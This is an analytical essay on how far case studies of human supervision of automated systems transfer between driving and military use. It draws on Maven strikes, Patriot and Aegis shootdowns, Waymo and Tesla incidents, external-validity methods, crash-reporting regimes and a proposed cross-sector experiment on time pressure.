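*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Maven's effect over a longer period. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the analysis with The Intercept in November. One case comes from Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

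In that case the AI contributed directly to the attack. It correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it or whether they are a threat. A test that scored only detection would have counted this as a success.

The broader analysis concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose afterwards, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This challenges claims that AI makes strikes more precise. But the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, and comparing the periods before and after its arrival cannot separate its effect from other changes.

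One such change came nine months earlier, in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Looser rules could have increased civilian deaths even if Maven had no effect on them or prevented some.

The number of strikes also affects the total number of civilian deaths. Older Airwars figures in Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* list 67 confirmed or alleged American actions under Presidents Bush and Obama, with 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths. Trump's first term had 276 actions, with 134 to 174 alleged deaths. The lower estimate of deaths more than doubled, but deaths per action fell from 0.9–2.3 to 0.5–0.6.

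Those figures do not show that Maven made strikes safer either, because they are grouped by presidency and Maven arrived almost a year into Trump's term. Only the military has the records for a fairer comparison, which would compare civilian deaths per strike between strikes planned with Maven and strikes planned without it, in the same months and under the same rules. It would also need to account for the kind of target, since commanders may have used Maven for the hardest ones.

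## Why does a single example not carry over from one sector to another?

People were in a position to prevent the death in Tempe, the school-bus passing in Austin, the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns and the strike on the Minab school. It is tempting to treat any one of these cases as evidence about human supervision everywhere. Whether that is justified depends on what the case is supposed to support:

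- **Possibility:** a failure of this kind can happen.
- **Cause:** it happened here for a particular reason.
- **Frequency:** it will happen elsewhere at a particular rate.

One case can prove that a failure is possible and give some evidence of its cause, but it is almost no evidence of how often the failure happens. In Austin, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then passed it because a remote agent answered its question wrongly. Anyone who plans to have staff advise an automated system now has to consider this kind of failure. The recordings may show why the agent was wrong. But nobody outside Waymo knows how many such questions its agents answer correctly, so the error rate could be one in 100 or one in 100,000.

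Knowing the number of opportunities does not help much if there were few. Patriot's 18% fratricide rate in 2003, for example, comes from only 11 engagements. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and it does not include the added uncertainty of applying the rate to a different weapon or war.

Failures of the same system may also have different causes. *Machine Failing* describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Teaching crews to question false tracks, the obvious lesson of 2003, would not have corrected this fault.

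### How driving and military use differ

| Difference | Driving | Military use | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' training | Car owners need none; taxi companies train remote staff | Armed forces train and qualify operators | Detection rate |
| Adversaries | Rare | An enemy tries to deceive or jam the system | Detection rate |
| Time to act | Seconds for a driver; longer for a remote agent if the car waits | Seconds or minutes in air defence; days or more for a planned strike | Detection rate |
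| Exposure data | Companies record miles but may not publish them | Few real engagements, and often no public count | Cost of measuring the rate |
| Repeatability | Similar situations recur millions of times | Crews may train for years before a short war | Cost of measuring the rate |
| Secrecy | Regulators publish crash reports, some with redactions | Armed forces can classify the failure and the inquiry | Cost of measuring the rate |
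| Who bears the harm | People in the car and other road users | Civilians, allies and the operators' own side | Cost of a missed error |
| Who can halt use | Owners, companies and regulators | Commanders and governments | Cost of a missed error |

Car owners mostly teach themselves to use driver assistance. In their 2024 study for Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues report that many drivers acquire it only because they bought a newer car, and that software updates come with written notes but no exam. They cite research in which drivers misunderstood or misused a system after only a few encounters. Armed forces can order their operators to train and requalify, though the Patriot crews show that training can also lead people to trust a system too much.

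An adversary can lower the detection rate by causing more of the errors that people tend to miss. Suppose officers catch 95% of ordinary errors but only 20% of one unusual kind. If that kind makes up 1% of errors, the officers catch 94% overall. If an enemy learns to provoke that kind until it makes up half of all errors, they catch 58%. Driverless taxis generally do not face an adversary who sets up difficult scenes, such as a school bus parked behind trees, to cause errors.

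How many errors a person should catch depends on who bears the harm and who can halt use, although these factors do not change how many the person does catch. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. In a war, the people who can withdraw a weapon may also depend on it, so a low detection rate could last much longer.

The division between rate and cost is approximate. For example, secrecy can lower the detection rate if it keeps officers from learning which of their decisions were wrong.

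A list of differences between sectors does not prove that nothing can carry over. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers readily list threats to validity but seldom state the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere.

### Correcting for a different mix of cases

Arithmetic can correct for some differences. Suppose a study finds that supervisors catch 90% of a machine's errors when they have ten seconds to respond, and 40% when they have two. In the study, 80% of the errors are slow cases, which leave ten seconds. Supervisors therefore catch 80% of all errors:

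0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

In another setting, only 10% of the errors are slow cases. If supervisors there perform equally well in each type of case, they catch 45%:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%.

A buyer who relied on the study's overall figure would expect people to miss 20 of every 100 errors, when they would actually miss 55. In general, the detection rate in the new setting is

*d*′ = Σ *d*(*z*) *p*′(*z*),

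where *d*(*z*) is the rate measured under condition *z*, and *p*′(*z*) is the share of the machine's errors that occur under that condition in the new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim use a formula of this kind to carry the results of a medical trial from Los Angeles to New York, where people are older.

The slow and fast shares must be calculated from the machine's errors, because their shares of all cases can be different. If 10% of all cases are slow, but the machine errs in 4% of slow cases and 1% of fast ones, 31% of its errors occur in slow cases. Supervisors would then catch 55% of all its errors.

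### When the correction fails

Reweighting assumes that supervisors catch 90% of slow errors and 40% of fast ones in both settings. If supervisors in the new setting have a worse display and catch only 70% of slow errors and 20% of fast ones, the true overall catch rate is 25%. Lowering the estimate from 80% to 45% then removes less than two-thirds of the overestimate.

This assumption is especially doubtful when the recorded condition stands in for something else. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, reweighting by age is reasonable because people of the same age may well respond to treatment alike in Los Angeles and New York. Reweighting by language skill may be wrong if skill matters only because it is associated with age. People in New York might reach a given level of skill at a younger age, so they could respond differently from people in Los Angeles with the same skill.

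Response time could mislead in the same way. Perhaps supervisors in the study missed fast errors because they happened to be busy with other tasks when those errors occurred. Supervisors elsewhere who have only one task might catch 90% of fast errors too, in which case the right estimate would be 90% instead of 45%. If nobody recorded workload, there would be no way to tell from the study's data whether workload or response time caused the misses.

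A design change can also alter the mix of conditions in which errors occur. Suppose drivers catch 90% of errors while watching the road and 40% while looking away, and a carmaker adds an alarm for drivers who look away. In a new market, drivers are watching the road when 30% of errors occur without the alarm, and 60% with it. To estimate the detection rate with the alarm, the carmaker has to use the 60% figure, which gives a rate of 70%, whereas the 30% figure would give 55%. Even then, if careful drivers are more likely to choose the alarm, the carmaker will attribute to the alarm some of the improvement that comes from their care.

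Pearl and Bareinboim have a method for deciding whether an effect can carry over. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that it works the same way in both. The researcher then tries to use the rules of the do-calculus to rewrite the effect so that the differences appear only in quantities observable in the new setting without an experiment. If this is possible, the effect carries over. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a graphical test for any such diagram. If every variable is marked, the original experiment is no help and the researcher must start again in the new setting.

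This works best within a sector. If a taxi company moved to another city with the same cars, screens and agents, it might need to mark only the mix of scenes as different, and reweighting would then be enough. Applying its agents' detection rate to officers who approve targets would require marking differences in training, the display, the available information and the enemy's influence. All of these can change how well people catch errors within each type of case, so reweighting by time alone cannot correct for them. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires knowing which mechanisms the settings share. For driving and targeting, that knowledge is scarce.

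An assurance case is a good place to record these assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The safety claim assumes that the camera can detect a worker's body heat through clothing, so it may hold only at sites that restrict what workers wear. The operator of another factory can check that assumption before reusing the claim.

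Findings about software probably carry over better than findings about the people supervising it. CNA's *AI Safety* (2019), a study for the US Navy, recommends that the Navy tackle technical risks with industry and universities, and use military experiments for risks tied to particular missions. If a car and a drone use similar image-recognition software, engineers who find a weakness in one have a good reason to test the other. How often a person catches the resulting errors still has to be measured separately for drivers and drone operators.

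### A different sector for each cause

The Georgetown study divides the causes of automation bias into three groups and illustrates each with a different sector.

| Cause | Cars | Airliners | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Tesla | | |
| Technical design | | Airbus and Boeing | |
| Organisation | | | Army and Navy |

Six of the nine combinations of cause and sector have no example. Comparing Tesla drivers with Patriot crews changes both the cause and the sector, so either could explain a difference between them. The cases illustrate Kahn and colleagues' framework well, as intended. They cannot show that problems come from users in cars and from organisations in the armed forces, though a reader could easily conclude this.

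The cases do not fit these labels neatly. In the Tesla case, Kahn and colleagues quote NHTSA's finding that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers engaged, which is a design problem. In the airliner case, they describe how Boeing failed to explain new software to pilots, which is an organisational problem.

They also recommend qualification standards because users misunderstand what systems can do. But they report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, missed exits while testing Autopilot in 2016 because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was "not a recommended use". Few users can have known more about the system, so people can rely too much on a system even when they know it well.

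Kahn and colleagues exclude time pressure, task difficulty, workload and stress from their study, though they note that these can strengthen or weaken automation bias. These factors probably differ greatly between a motorway, a cockpit and a warship in battle. The study also focuses on accidents and does not report how often the same designs and training led to safe outcomes.

Its comparisons within a sector are more informative. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that stop pilots from flying outside the safe range, while Boeing aircraft warn pilots but let them override the limits. Pilots of both do the same job and have similar professional training, so differences between cars and aircraft cannot explain a difference between the two designs.

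Comparing Airbus and Boeing still does not show which design is safer. Both makers' aircraft are generally safe, and both have had disasters. In 2009 Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed after ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after problems with software that had been poorly explained. But Kahn and colleagues suggest that this software may have departed from Boeing's design principles, so the crashes are weak evidence against letting pilots override the limits.

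The comparison between the Army and Navy also holds the sector constant, but the shootdowns happened 15 years apart, one on land and one at sea. In *Case Studies*, a review of research designs in political science, Levy notes that cases alike in every respect but one are hard to find. He adds that comparing one state with itself over time is often easier, because much about it changes slowly.

Breaking Defense (2017) drew the same lesson from Patriot, a Tesla crash and Air France 447. Igor Cherepinsky of the helicopter maker Sikorsky told the publication that designers who don't know how to automate something hand control back to a person, who may have no chance of succeeding. A feature shared by accidents in very different settings is a plausible cause of them. Levy traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of agreement". But a collection of accidents leaves out successful handovers,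 which share the feature too.

### Examples invented for the method

Papers that propose a method for analysing human-machine teams often demonstrate it on one invented example. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, for instance, uses only a fictional airport. It presents the method as a starting point that analysts should adapt to each context.

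An invented example can explain a method well and show that someone can carry out its steps. It cannot show how many real failures the method would find or miss, because the people who invent the example also decide what can go wrong in it. Real cases are harder to control, and Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that researchers who study a case in depth typically find that the material contradicts their assumptions and have to revise their hypotheses.

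### What a well-chosen case can establish

Flyvbjerg argues, against the common view, that researchers can generalise from a single case. He notes that the psychologist Donald Campbell once dismissed single-case studies as having almost no scientific value, but later became one of their strongest defenders. The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that case studies are most valuable for testing theories, the stage at which researchers usually value them least.

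Their argument depends on choosing the case well. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful firms probably did too.

Eckstein called such tests crucial cases. A theory is badly damaged if it fails in a "most likely" case, where it is expected to succeed, and gains impressive support if it succeeds in a "least likely" case, where it is expected to fail. Levy calls the reasoning behind least likely cases the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere".

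Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a method of supervision works everywhere. A method that works everywhere would pass a trial in the easiest setting 99% of the time, and one that works only in some places would pass 90% of the time. A pass therefore raises the regulator's confidence from 50% to just 52%, but a failure cuts it to 9%. Levy adds that the theory must make fairly precise predictions, the measurements must be accurate, and researchers must decide in advance what would count against the theory.

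The setting of the Tempe crash was less favourable than it first appears. Uber paid a trained operator to watch the road, but she worked alone, her supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and the software did not alert her in time. That she looked at her phone therefore does not necessarily mean ordinary car owners are even more likely to do so.

Flyvbjerg made a similar mistake. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study whether rational planning could withstand political power, because planning was unusually strong there. Halfway through the study, he found that the local business lobby was unusually strong too. He warns that no general rule can identify a critical case with certainty.

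Choosing a crucial case is even harder across sectors than within one, because neither driving nor military use is easier in every respect. Officers usually have more training than car owners, but they also face an enemy. We cannot assume that officers will fail because drivers did, or that drivers will fail because officers did in battle. Within a sector, it is sometimes clearer which setting is easier. A crew that misreads a display in a calm exercise, for example, will probably misread it in combat too.

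A single case can also refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Levy notes that one accurately measured case can be enough to refute a claim that a condition is sufficient for an outcome. The Minab strike refutes the claim that an organisation will correct a wrong record if it has enough time. The US military had years to correct its target database, but the database stayed wrong. This refutes the claim for every sector, because the claim was about every organisation. However, most useful assurance claims allow some errors. A claim that remote agents are right at least 98.4% of the time can still be true after one wrong answer.

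### Tracing the cause within a case

Process tracing uses detailed evidence from within a case to test explanations of what happened. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing or failing them proves. The false report that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending can illustrate all four. Two possible explanations are that the crew of the Vincennes, under stress, saw the attack they expected, and that a sailor entered the airliner's old track number after Aegis had reassigned it.

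- **Straw in the wind:** The crew were in a battle. This slightly favours the stress explanation, but people under stress often read displays correctly.
- **Hoop:** The crew must have expected an attack before the false report. If they had not, this version of the stress explanation would fail. They had, which keeps it alive without proving it.
- **Smoking gun:** A recording of a sailor noticing the correct altitude and dismissing it would strongly support the stress explanation. The absence of such a recording would prove little.
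- **Doubly decisive:** A reliable record of which track number the sailor entered could settle the other explanation. The old number would all but confirm it, and the new number would rule it out.

In practice, evidence is rarely this clear. The methodologist James Mahoney warns that doubts about the evidence can reduce a hoop or smoking-gun test to a straw-in-the-wind test. In a 2019 addendum, Collier emphasizes that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, stress could have made the sailor more likely to enter the wrong number. The two defences of single cases are not always compatible either. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen see no sense in combining process tracing with most-likely and least-likely cases.

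Process tracing works best for explaining the case being studied. According to an abstract of Mahoney's article, its tests combine existing generalisations with observations from one case to draw conclusions about that case. For example, investigators can interpret the track number only if they already know how Aegis assigns numbers. That general knowledge comes from outside the case, so even a good explanation of the shootdown does not show how often other crews make the same mistake.

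In *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, Blatter calls the conclusions that process tracing supports beyond the case "possibilistic generalization". Such a conclusion can still be useful in another sector if it describes a specific mechanism. An engineer at a driverless taxi company who reads about the track numbers can check whether the company's software ever reassigns a car's number while a remote agent is still answering that car's question.

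## Which case studies would support claims across sectors?

Case studies best support claims across sectors when they differ in only one important respect. Comparing two organisations that use the same machine can show how much training and staffing matter. Comparing two sectors that give people the same task can show whether a finding about people in one sector also holds in the other. Including successes and near misses shows whether a suspected cause of accidents is also present when no accident occurs.

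*Machine Failing* comes closest to such a design. Ding compares three accidents with one success, and the cases differ in contractor, setting and type of hazard, so a shared cause is easier to spot. But all four cases are American and military. Ding chose American cases partly because interviewees and archives were easier to reach. He also doubts that lessons from civilian fields such as airlines, where safety comes first, apply to armed forces that must also win. Driving is closer to the military than airlines are in this respect, because developers also weigh safety against other goals. Uber, for example, suppressed emergency braking to avoid violent stops for false alarms.

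### A grid of tasks and outcomes

The grid below sorts cases by what the person had to do, because the same task can occur in both sectors.

| Task | Driving: harm | Driving: success or near miss | Military: harm | Military: success or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know who is steering | Autopilot crashes after accidental overrides | 16,446 takeovers on real roads | USS John S. McCain, 2017 | None found |
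| Respond to an urgent hazard | Tempe, 2018 | No public count | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's missile interceptions, 2003 |
| Judge the machine's question or output | Tesla remote-operator collision | School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Maven-assisted attack in Syria, 2019 | None found |
| Check stored information before acting | None found | None found | Minab, 2026 | Update of North Korean target records |
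| Correct a known fault in time | None found | Waymo's school-bus software, 2025 | Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Scheduling software in the Kabul airlift, 2021 |

Four of the six cells without a usable case are for successes and near misses, because few people investigate events that end well. Some of the filled cells contain weak cases. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla told NHTSA about a crash classed as a remote-operator collision. Tesla's staff may drive cars remotely, so the crash may not be a case of bad advice. The North Korean update counts as a success only in the sense that staff finished it, because nobody has published how many errors remained.

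The best pair of case studies across sectors concerns steering. In August 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors. The crew had moved steering control to another console without realising it, and believed they had lost the ability to steer. Some Tesla drivers may have made a similar mistake by thinking Autopilot was still steering after they accidentally overrode it. In both cases, people controlling a vehicle in traffic may have been wrong about who or what was steering it. The pair is imperfect because control of the ship passed between two crew stations, whereas control of the car passed from software to a driver.

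The last row of the grid has a useful contrast between two military cases. Specialists had a patch for Patriot's tracking fault but had not prioritized it before a Scud missile killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers repaired the Kabul airlift's software within hours.

Researchers would have to arrange case studies that compare two groups using the same machine, but two such comparisons are feasible. Waymo's agents in the United States and abroad respond to requests from the same cars. If the company sent both groups recordings of the same scenes, neither the cars nor the scenes could explain a difference in their error rates. Several countries use Patriot, and crews from two of them could judge the same recorded tracks on the same software version. Comparing the crews' past engagements would provide much weaker evidence, because they faced different enemies and air traffic.

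### What each case has to record

Investigators can compare cases only if they record the same things about each. The table applies eight fields to one case from each sector.

| Field | Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | Patriot and the Tornado, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | Car asks, agent answers, car decides whether to move | Patriot classifies, crew probably decides whether to fire |
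| What the person saw, and when | Unpublished | A missile symbol, then no IFF reply |
| Time available | Unpublished | About a minute, or less than ten seconds |
| Training | Unclear | Drills, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Software version | The recall version or a later one | A version known to misclassify aircraft |
| Exposure | Number of similar questions unpublished | 11 engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights |
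| What the assurance case had claimed | Unpublished | No tested claim about crews |
| Which claim failed | The agent's answer and the car's own check | The classification and the crew's check |

The final two fields are most often missing, and they have to come from a document written before the event, because after an accident an organisation can easily say it never relied on the safeguard that failed. A company that had claimed its cars would reject bad advice should have to report that this claim failed, even if it also blames the agent.

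The record also needs an agreed definition of an event. The Patriot count above gives a fratricide rate of two in 11, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, because it includes a Patriot radar that locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile, and nobody was hurt. Both definitions are defensible, but using one for Patriot and the other for another weapon would make the comparison misleading.

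### Which reporting systems could supply the records?

No existing system collects all eight fields.

| System | Coverage | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | Crashes above set thresholds | No mileage, and no mistakes without a crash | Operating; NHTSA sought a three-year extension in May 2026 |
| UN in-service reporting | Critical and significant occurrences | Little about remote staff; unclear definitions | Expected to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
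| NASA's aviation reporting system | Voluntary reports, including near misses | No error rates | Operating since 1976 |
| US military mishap investigations | Mainly deaths, injuries and damage | Confidential findings; little about software design | Operating; publication varies |
| Public AI incident databases | Mainly events reported in the press | No exposure data; few technical details | Operating and open to the public |

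**US crash reporting** has the most data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before, a window long enough to include most failed takeovers. In *Supporting Statements Part A*, NHTSA's case for extending the order, Roach (2026) expects about 9,574 reports a year, including 3,704 first reports on Level 2 cars and 5,425 on driverless ones. The order names 106 companies.

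These reports are better for finding cases than for comparing companies. NHTSA warns that differences in how cars transmit crash data distort the counts, and companies do not have to report mileage or fleet size. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold three of the most useful items for comparing cases: the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the description of the crash.

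The order has also become narrower. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* says that Level 2 crashes that only require a tow truck have been exempt since June 2025. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly report saying so. NHTSA says the old rules imposed work that rarely helped its investigations, which is a fair reason for a regulator looking for defects. Researchers lose more, because a company that files nothing may now have had no crashes or have failed to report one.

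Two bills in Congress would add mileage data. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, was in committee as of May 2026 and would create a national repository for crash and mileage data (PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026)). The repository would replace NHTSA's order, and states could not demand crash reports that it already covers (Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In testimony on a January draft, Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, objected that it left out incidents without a crash and let manufacturers hide details. He also complained that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases (Smart Cities Dive). Without those documents, nobody outside the company could identify which claim had failed.

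The other bill fits the common record better. It would require reports of monthly mileage by model, software version, road type and location, and details of unplanned stops (Congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*). But it apparently would not require a report when a car wrongly passes a school bus without stopping or hitting anything.

**UN in-service reporting** will cover more than crashes. Manufacturers will have to report critical and significant occurrences, and vehicles will have to store safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. But Britain told the drafting group in October 2026 that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent and that the rules omit the recording of remote termination (GlobalAutoRegs). The European Commission proposed measurable criteria, indicators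 based on near misses, and confidentiality rules for sharing data. The group expects final drafts of its next amendments by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

Near-miss indicators look promising for drivers. The Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In that research, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Such an indicator would still miss the Austin incident, because a car can pass a stopped bus illegally without coming close to anything. For remote staff, the equivalent of a near miss is a wrong answer that the car rejected, and companies would have to log those separately.

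**Aviation's reporting system** is the best model for collecting mistakes that cause no harm. NASA receives the reports and removes names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how often a mistake happens, but they can reveal what someone saw and believed. A similar body could let remote agents report mistakes without their employer learning of them.

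**Military mishap investigations** can reconstruct an event in great detail, but much of that detail stays secret. The US Air Force typically runs a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate investigation that produces a public report. *Machine Failing* says that boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the system's design, because their members are usually military operators who do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Their reports are therefore likely to be stronger on training and the division of tasks than on software.

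**Public AI incident databases** rely heavily on news coverage, so they are unlikely to include secret military failures or wrong answers that nobody noticed. They can still help researchers find cases for the empty cells of the grid.

### The same errors for drivers, agents and officers

Even with better reports, researchers could not separate the effects of training, equipment and workload after the event. An experiment could hold the errors and the time limits constant.

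Participants would watch an object move, see software's prediction of whether it will cross a marked line, and accept or reject that prediction. In the plain version, drivers, remote agents and air-defence operators would all see the same dots on the same screen. In the job version, each group would use familiar equipment, and the same movements would represent a pedestrian for drivers, a vehicle for remote agents and an aircraft track for air-defence operators. The planted errors would therefore be identical in both versions and for all three groups.

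Each person would judge 800 predictions per version, half with a five-second limit and half with a 30-second limit. Each version would take just under four hours at most. One prediction in 20 would be wrong for half the participants in each group, and one in five for the other half. All participants would see the same 40 errors at the same points, and the main analysis would use only those errors. Researchers would report rejections of correct predictions separately.

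The hypothesis is that time pressure makes people miss errors in the same way in every sector. The groups need not be equally good. Air-defence operators might catch more errors than drivers at both time limits, as long as the shorter limit costs both groups about as much. The researchers would publish these rules before collecting any data:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The detection rate falls by a similar amount in all groups, in both versions | Supports a common mechanism |
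| Similar falls in the plain version, different ones in the job version | People respond alike, but their equipment or instructions change the effect |
| Different falls in the plain version | Refutes a common mechanism for time pressure |
| A fall of less than five percentage points in every group | Time pressure at these limits explains few missed errors |

Two falls are "similar" if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within ten percentage points of zero, and "different" if the whole interval lies more than ten points from zero. Any other result is inconclusive.

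With 100 people in each group, the interval would extend about five points either way. This assumes that people catch 80% of errors when given 30 seconds and 60% when given five seconds, and that the size of this fall varies between individuals with a standard deviation of ten points. If the true falls were identical, the groups would have about a 90% chance of being judged similar in each version. Comparing the effect of rare and common errors between groups would be less precise, at about ten points either way, because each person experiences only one of the two error rates.

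A short pilot study would have to come first. If a group catches nearly every error in five seconds, its results cannot show a fall, and it would look different from the others only because the task was too easy for it.

Remote agents would be the hardest participants to recruit. A hundred would be a third of Waymo's remote workforce in February 2026, so several companies would probably have to take part. The experiment also has no enemy and no risk of death, and it lasts two days instead of months. A positive result would justify using one sector's findings about time pressure to choose tests in another, but not applying a detection rate measured in one sector to the other.

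### Secrecy, lawsuits and small numbers

Classification is the main obstacle to filling in the military half of the grid. As a compromise, outside reviewers with security clearances could fill in the common record and publish a redacted summary. For Minab, they could state whether the screen showed the age of the target record, without revealing any intelligence source. The NTSB, a civilian agency, set a partial precedent when it investigated the McCain collision and reported on it publicly. But that accident happened in peacetime and involved a civilian tanker, so armed forces would probably resist a similar investigation of a strike. Because readers have to take a redacted summary partly on trust, the command under review should not choose the reviewers, and the reviewers should list every field they withheld.

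**Commercial secrecy** is easier to work around, because comparisons rarely require the exact information a company wants to protect. A company could label its software versions A, B and C, so that readers could see whether errors rose after an update without learning what had changed. It could also publish exposure as a range. If agents gave 20 wrong answers to between 10,000 and 12,000 questions about school buses, their error rate was between 0.17% and 0.20%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

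**Legal liability** discourages companies from writing down which claim failed. After the $243 million verdict against Tesla, any manufacturer's lawyers would worry about admitting in writing that a safeguard did not work. American law already bars the NTSB's conclusions about an accident from damages suits, although its factual findings can be used. Legislators could extend similar protection to the last field of the common record, but it should cover only that field. If it also covered recordings and software logs, injured people would lose evidence they need, and companies could hide facts by putting them in a safety report.

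**The small number of cases** is the hardest problem to solve, because changing the confidentiality rules would not create more of them. Near misses and exercises can add some if investigators record them the same way as accidents. But near misses and accidents may differ in their causes, not just in luck, so researchers should check whether the same claims fail in both before pooling them. Redaction is also less effective when incidents are rare. Removing the names from a report on the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 would protect nobody, because readers would recognize the only incident of its kind.
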